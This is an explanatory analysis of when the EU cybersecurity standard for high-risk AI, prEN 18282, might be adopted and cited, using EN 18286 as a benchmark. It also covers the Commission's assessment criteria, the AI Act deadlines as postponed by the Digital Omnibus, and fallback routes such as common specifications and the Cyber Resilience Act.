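EN 18286 is the first standard to go from enquiry to citation under the AI Act. Its enquiry was due on 10 September 2025 and opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

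The 12 July date is probably when the finished text became available, since CEN and CENELEC had already approved the standard in June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) shows that 19 October, which some reports associate with the citation, is the day the Commission announced it.

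The table applies the intervals for EN 18286 to prEN 18282. Both closing dates assume a twelve-week enquiry.

| Step | EN 18286 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 17 January 2027 (at the same pace) |
| Citation | 14 October 2026 | 21 April 2027 (at the same pace) |

The April date is an illustration based on a single case. prEN 18282 could move faster because the Commission now has experience of citing an AI Act standard, it demanded a rewrite of this draft before the enquiry, and CEN has since shortened the formal vote. But EN 18286 covered quality management, an easier subject, and its working group had reached unanimous agreement before its enquiry. WG 5 may have more contested comments to deal with.

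The June catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, five days from the date in the table. The catalogue probably doesn't independently confirm the table's date. It listed 31 January 2027 for EN 18286, which came out more than six months before that. Both catalogue dates seem to be the project's start date plus the 119 weeks of the full procedure, rather than estimates based on how the text is progressing.

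There is no newer public date for prEN 18282 than 12 January 2027. Even if that date is right, it is 12 days after the end of the Technical Boards' target period, the fourth quarter of 2026.

EN 18286 also gives reason to doubt how much time the October 2025 measures save. It took about 24 weeks to get from the end of its enquiry to adoption, roughly the time that skipping the formal vote and postponing the comments was supposed to save. Perhaps JTC 21 did not make full use of the new rule, or editing and other checks took up the time. Either way, a positive vote on prEN 18282 would not necessarily lead to publication within weeks.

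### How the vote affects the date

If the enquiry vote was positive and JTC 21 follows the October measure, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a formal vote. The April estimate fits this outcome best.

JTC 21 might still prefer to correct the text first, if the October measure leaves it that choice. Technical changes would then require a formal vote. With a final draft submitted on 5 December, editing and the new four-week ballot would last until early February 2027, and ratification would follow in early March. The Commission cited EN 18286 in 94 days from its adoption, and the same interval would put the citation of prEN 18282 in June. Checking the proofs and distributing the text would add some weeks. If the formal vote failed, the committee would need a second vote on a modified text.

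A negative enquiry vote would cause a much longer delay. JTC 21 cannot drop a requested standard on its own, so it would probably hold a second enquiry, which normally takes 25 weeks. Even if a revised text had been ready on 5 December, the second enquiry would end in late May 2027. If the standard then moved at the same pace as EN 18286, it would be cited in February 2028.

Opening the second enquiry with only the English text could save up to eight weeks, but citation would still fall in late December 2027. A rejected draft would therefore probably miss the date when the first high-risk rules apply, unless CEN and CENELEC published the new text much faster than they published EN 18286.

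### How the Commission will assess the standard

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail and check the final drafts before citing the standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it keeps improving its reviews, partly to avoid legal challenges. A weak standard would therefore be a legal risk for the Commission as well as a technical problem for the companies that use it.

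The AI Office will use the checklist from the February 2025 review, which the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist covers clarity, reproducibility and a standard's relationship to the law. A standard must be consistent with EU legislation, and it should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.

The Commission's 2025 request also requires CEN and CENELEC to describe in each standard which parts of the law it covers. prEN 18282 does so in Annex ZA, which links the standard's clauses to the AI Act.

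Two features of the May 2026 draft could attract attention under these criteria:

- Definitions: the draft adapts several terms from EU law. For example, it changes "may" to "can" in the Act's definition of an AI system, to follow the drafting rules for standards. This is a small change, but it alters legal wording.
- Alternative measures: reviewers could ask whether the provider's freedom to replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable leaves too much room for arbitrary decisions.

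Neither feature necessarily prevents citation, and Commission officials presumably saw both when they reviewed the draft before the enquiry. The flexibility may be unavoidable while some defences are still immature.

The draft's dependence on other standards affects its users more than its citation. It has no normative references, so a provider doesn't formally need another standard to apply it. But WG 5 intended it to be used alongside the other AI Act standards, and the security risks it covers feed into the provider's overall risk management. Portail Qualité's list showed that the risk management standard, prEN 18228, was also still under development, so the Commission could cite the cybersecurity standard before prEN 18228 is finished.

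If prEN 18282 fails the assessment, CEN and CENELEC would normally have to revise it. The AI Act allows the presumption of conformity to attach to "parts" of a standard, so the Commission may be able to exclude a faulty clause and still give legal effect to the rest. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it would reconsider writing common specifications itself if a finished standard proved inadequate.

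### The request expires in February 2027

Under the European Commission's 2025 decision, the standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, about seven weeks before the illustrative citation date. The expiry probably won't matter if CEN and CENELEC publish the standard in January, because they would have delivered it under a valid request and the Commission's duty to assess it comes from Regulation 1025/2012.

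A formal vote would push publication past the expiry date, and the decision contains no rule for late standards. The Commission would then probably extend the request, as it did in 2025 when it replaced the first one. An extension would be a small legal step, but the 2025 replacement took almost five months from draft to adoption.

### How much time is left before the rules apply

The EU gave the standard more time by postponing the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules would otherwise have applied.

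There are now two dates, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the categories listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment software. This is 16 months later than before.
- August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, which are those in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as lifts.

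Both are calendar dates, so a further delay to the standard would not move them. If the Commission cites prEN 18282 on 21 April 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have 225 days to use it before the rules apply. That is a reasonable margin, but the enquiry opened 253 days late, and another delay of that length would use up all of it.

The margin is also smaller in practice, because a provider has to choose its security measures, test them and write the documentation before it can put a system on the market. Citation in November 2027 would come before the legal date but too late to guide most of this work. Providers can start with the published standard while they wait for citation, or even with the May 2026 draft, which DIN sells from €149.80. However, the final text may differ from the draft, or the Commission may refuse to cite it.

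### What providers can use if the standard is late

Without a cited standard, a provider has to show for itself that it complies with Article 15(5), though it can refer to the uncited text in its explanation. Three other sources may also help.

#### Commission guidance

The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. It was also considering other measures, which it said would have to be ready when the legal obligations begin. Guidance is probably the quickest option and would show companies what the Commission expects, but it would not give them the presumption of conformity.

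#### Common specifications

Common specifications would be the closest substitute for the standard, because a system that follows them gets the presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, as JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act* explains.

The Commission may adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC do not deliver a requested standard on time, among other reasons. That condition seems to be met, since the deadline was 31 August 2025. However, under a recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. The Commission stressed that complexity in its 2025 request, so it would have some difficulty arguing that complexity was not a cause.

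When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans for common specifications. Writing them would take time, and its officials would face the same technical problems as WG 5. The Commission would also have to repeal them once it cited a standard covering the same requirements, so companies might have to adapt twice. Common specifications make most sense if prEN 18282 fails its vote or the Commission's assessment, and much less if the standard is only a few months late.

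The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation would clarify the use of common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim documents, and a late draft of prEN 18282 might qualify as one, but the new rules may come too late for December 2027.

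#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers have a third option under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Article 12 of that Act treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements too.
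3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The third condition limits how much work this saves. A manufacturer still has to show that the system is secure enough for Article 15, including against attacks such as data poisoning, and would have to do so without the standard written for that purpose. The option is also open only to products within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers installable software, for instance, but excludes medical devices and cars.

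A company that turned to Article 12 because prEN 18282 was late could end up waiting for standards for the Cyber Resilience Act instead. That Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems, and its supporting standards are also at an early stage. CEN and CENELEC published the first one only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.
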